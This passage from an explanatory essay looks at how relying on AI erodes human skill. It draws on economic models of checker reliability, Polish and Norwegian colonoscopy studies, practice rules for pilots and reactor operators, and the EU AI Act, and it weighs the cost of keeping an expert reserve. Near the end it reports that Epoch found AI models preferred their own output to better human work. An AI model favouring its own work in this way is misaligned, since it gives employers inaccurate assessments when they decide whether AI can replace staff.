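The employer may have cheaper ways to get through a failure, such as using a second checker, postponing decisions, suspending the service or calling in outside experts. It could also tell staff to flag anything doubtful. If they are allowed to wrongly flag 20% of good cases, the staff who had relied on the best checker catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when it fails, and a 90% target requires a skill level of only 4.26. A payroll office could delay one correct payment in five for a few days, but an emergency department could not delay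 its patients like that.

A minimum standard need not cost much. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker, for organisations that start with the same level of skill.

| Checker | Lowest cost per period | Extra cost of the minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 | 1.835 |
| Middle | 1.203 | 0 | 1.203 |
| Best | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.807 |

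Keeping the minimum human checking ability adds 15% to costs with the best checker, but the total is still a third lower than with the middle checker. An employer can therefore buy the best checker and spend some of the savings on keeping people able to work without it. It has to do this deliberately, because it would not keep that ability if it only minimised its expected costs.

An employer that bears only part of the harm will keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its staff catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. Many public services are in this position. For example, when HMRC cut its phone staff, taxpayers bore most of the harm from waiting.

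### Workers who can take their skill elsewhere

Gan and Gan assume that staff help catch errors even when the checker is working. In the model by Singh and colleagues, the AI does the job better than the worker, and the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI fails. The firm decides how much of the work to pass through the worker. Passing more through lowers output now but keeps the worker in practice.

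For a firm whose workers cannot leave, improvements in the AI's capability make no difference to this decision, because the AI's best output has no bearing on how well the worker copes without it. Improvements in reliability lead the firm to involve the worker less. They also make skill harder to maintain. The share of the work that has to pass through a worker to keep their skill steady is

*γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*)

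where *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *γ* is how fast skill fades and *φ* is how fast people learn. With the values from one of the paper's examples, 0.3 for *γ* and 0.5 for *φ*, the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A firm with a very reliable AI would have to give up nearly all the benefit of automation to keep its workers' skill from fading.

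That conclusion is too pessimistic for jobs in which people can practise on a simulator. The model assumes that people learn both from working with the AI and from dealing with its real failures, so they learn little when failures are rare. Airline pilots, for example, can use a simulator to practise landing after an engine failure without waiting for a real one.

The two models differ on capability because they describe different jobs. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI tool contributes something even when the tool works, so a better tool reduces the value of the radiologist's skill, as in Gan and Gan's model. A remote operator who takes over when a driverless car gets stuck is more like the worker in the other model, and how often the cars get stuck matters more than how well they otherwise drive.

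Singh and colleagues find that firms may maintain the skills of different workers when staff can change employer. A firm that only wants a fallback focuses on its least-skilled workers, because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. A firm that has to compete for staff focuses on people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because they gain most from a job that builds their skill. It may then keep its best workers but have too few others who can step in. When workers can leave, a more capable AI leads firms to involve them more, while a more reliable AI can lead firms to involve them either more or less.

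Competition can also lead firms to leave training to one another. In one example with two identical firms, one keeps its workers fully involved and earns 7.465 per worker. The other does nothing to build skill, later recruits from the same pool, and earns 7.732. It benefits from skill built elsewhere, as did the railway company that recruited technicians from the other nine.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

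*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. Each of the nineteen doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

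The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 afterwards. The true fall in the detection rate could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The observed fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The detection rate fell by 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the fourteen men, though the men's fall could be chance. It fell most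 at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as often happens when an unusually good spell ends. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had practised medicine for almost 28 years on average, and the study covered only three months of AI use. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. If so, their performance might recover quickly, without the retraining that a loss of skill would require.

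A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
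|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of up to about 5 points, so the result does not completely contradict the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had been learning for roughly a year and a half by the final phase, which could hide some loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

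The studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If they are right, a hospital whose AI breaks down should expect the Polish result in the first few days and something closer to the Norwegian one later. It would need extra care at the start of a breakdown more than a large reserve of staff. But neither study followed doctors who had used AI for ten years, or who had never learned to work without it. A recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

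Hospitals also have good reason to keep using the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the AI raised adenoma detection among doctors at every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals.

### Rules that require people to stay in practice

Some regulators already require regular practice, and Gan and Gan describe two examples from the United States. Licensed reactor operators, such as those at Diablo Canyon, must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

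Research on pilots supports the emphasis on recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand, and recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience did. But Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to handle the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. A rule that measures practice by counting landings could therefore miss a decline in those mental skills.

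Encouraging practice achieves less when no one measures it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

The European Union's AI Act is less specific about practice. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the temptation to trust them too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the law does not specify how those people should keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. A bank could appoint an experienced lending officer to oversee its AI and find five years later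 that she can no longer assess a loan herself.

Approving the AI's work all day would not necessarily keep her in practice. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. They recommend that employers train staff to recognise the signs and rotate them between tasks.

An employer can test whether its staff still have the skill by planting known errors among cases it has already verified, switching off the checker, and counting the errors staff catch and the good cases they reject. With 100 cases of each kind, the test can distinguish staff who catch half of all errors from staff who catch 90%. It cannot detect the skill lost over a single period in Gan and Gan's illustration, so the employer would have to repeat it or combine results from many people. The employer can also run the checker alone on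 the same cases. If staff and checker together do worse than expected from their separate scores, the staff may be deferring to the checker when they should trust their own judgement.

### If AI becomes reliable first

This practice and training could be wasted. If AI becomes reliable while enough experts are still around, the employer will have paid for a reserve it never uses, and some trainees will have spent years learning a job that no longer exists. The teamsters' history lends this objection some support, since trucks arrived before cities ran out of people to drive horses. AI is also spreading far faster than trucks did. Singh and colleagues report that AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, up from about half in late 2025.

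How long an employer can safely wait before training new staff depends on how much spare skill it has. If it has 30% more than it needs and loses 10% a year, it will have enough for about two and a half years. If AI is reliable by then, the employer loses nothing by waiting. But if new staff take four years to train, it would have to start training them now to limit any shortage, before it knows whether AI will be ready.

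Late-2026 tests suggest that AI is not yet reliable enough to replace skilled workers. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at fewer than half of ShellBench's everyday office tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An employer using the index to choose between them would have missed a large difference in how much work its staff would have to correct.

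Epoch's test covers only one organisation, which has demanding standards, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test also measures AI at a single point while it is improving very quickly. A model that does 82% of what an employer wants today could be good enough in a year. The test is therefore a reason to keep experts now, but a poor guide to how many an employer will need in 2030.

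Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer should be wary of letting an AI system judge when AI is good enough to replace its staff. Someone has to supply test cases with answers known to be right, and in many jobs that takes an expert. An employer that has lost its experts would have to hire outside ones to check whether AI can do the work.

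Since nobody knows when AI will be reliable in a given job, an employer can treat the reserve as insurance. Suppose the reserve costs $1 million a year for four years, and a shortage of experts would cost $20 million. The reserve is worth paying for if there is more than a 20% chance that the AI will be late enough to cause the shortage. If replacements take only six weeks to train, the shortage might cost $300,000, and the reserve would be a waste of money even if the AI were certain to be late.

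Training time therefore matters more than the exact forecast. A helpline like HMRC's needs little or no reserve of staff because it can fix a shortage by hiring within months. Jobs such as radiology or Canadian federal payroll take years to learn, so an employer that waits for proof that AI has fallen short will start training people years too late.

A reserve also doesn't have to be permanent. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure, developed at the bank Santander's AI research lab, for deciding which jobs to automate. It scores several risks from 0 to 1, including the risk that the organisation could not cope if the AI failed. If that score is 0.70 or more, the employer keeps people in the job. The procedure assumes that the score falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, so an employer would keep staff in a job that scores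 0.75 today and reconsider in about two and a half years.

The researchers chose the threshold and the yearly change by judgement. If the risk actually falls by 0.05 a year, the review should come after one year. An employer could avoid guessing by regularly using its own cases to test the AI, and taking on no more trainees once the AI has passed several tests in a row. Retirements would then shrink the reserve without redundancies.

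The trainees still take a risk, because the employer may disband the reserve just as they qualify. They can reasonably ask for an obsolescence rent, which is extra pay for the risk that their skills become obsolete, or for a guarantee of other work if the AI succeeds. The employer has to include either one in the cost of the reserve.
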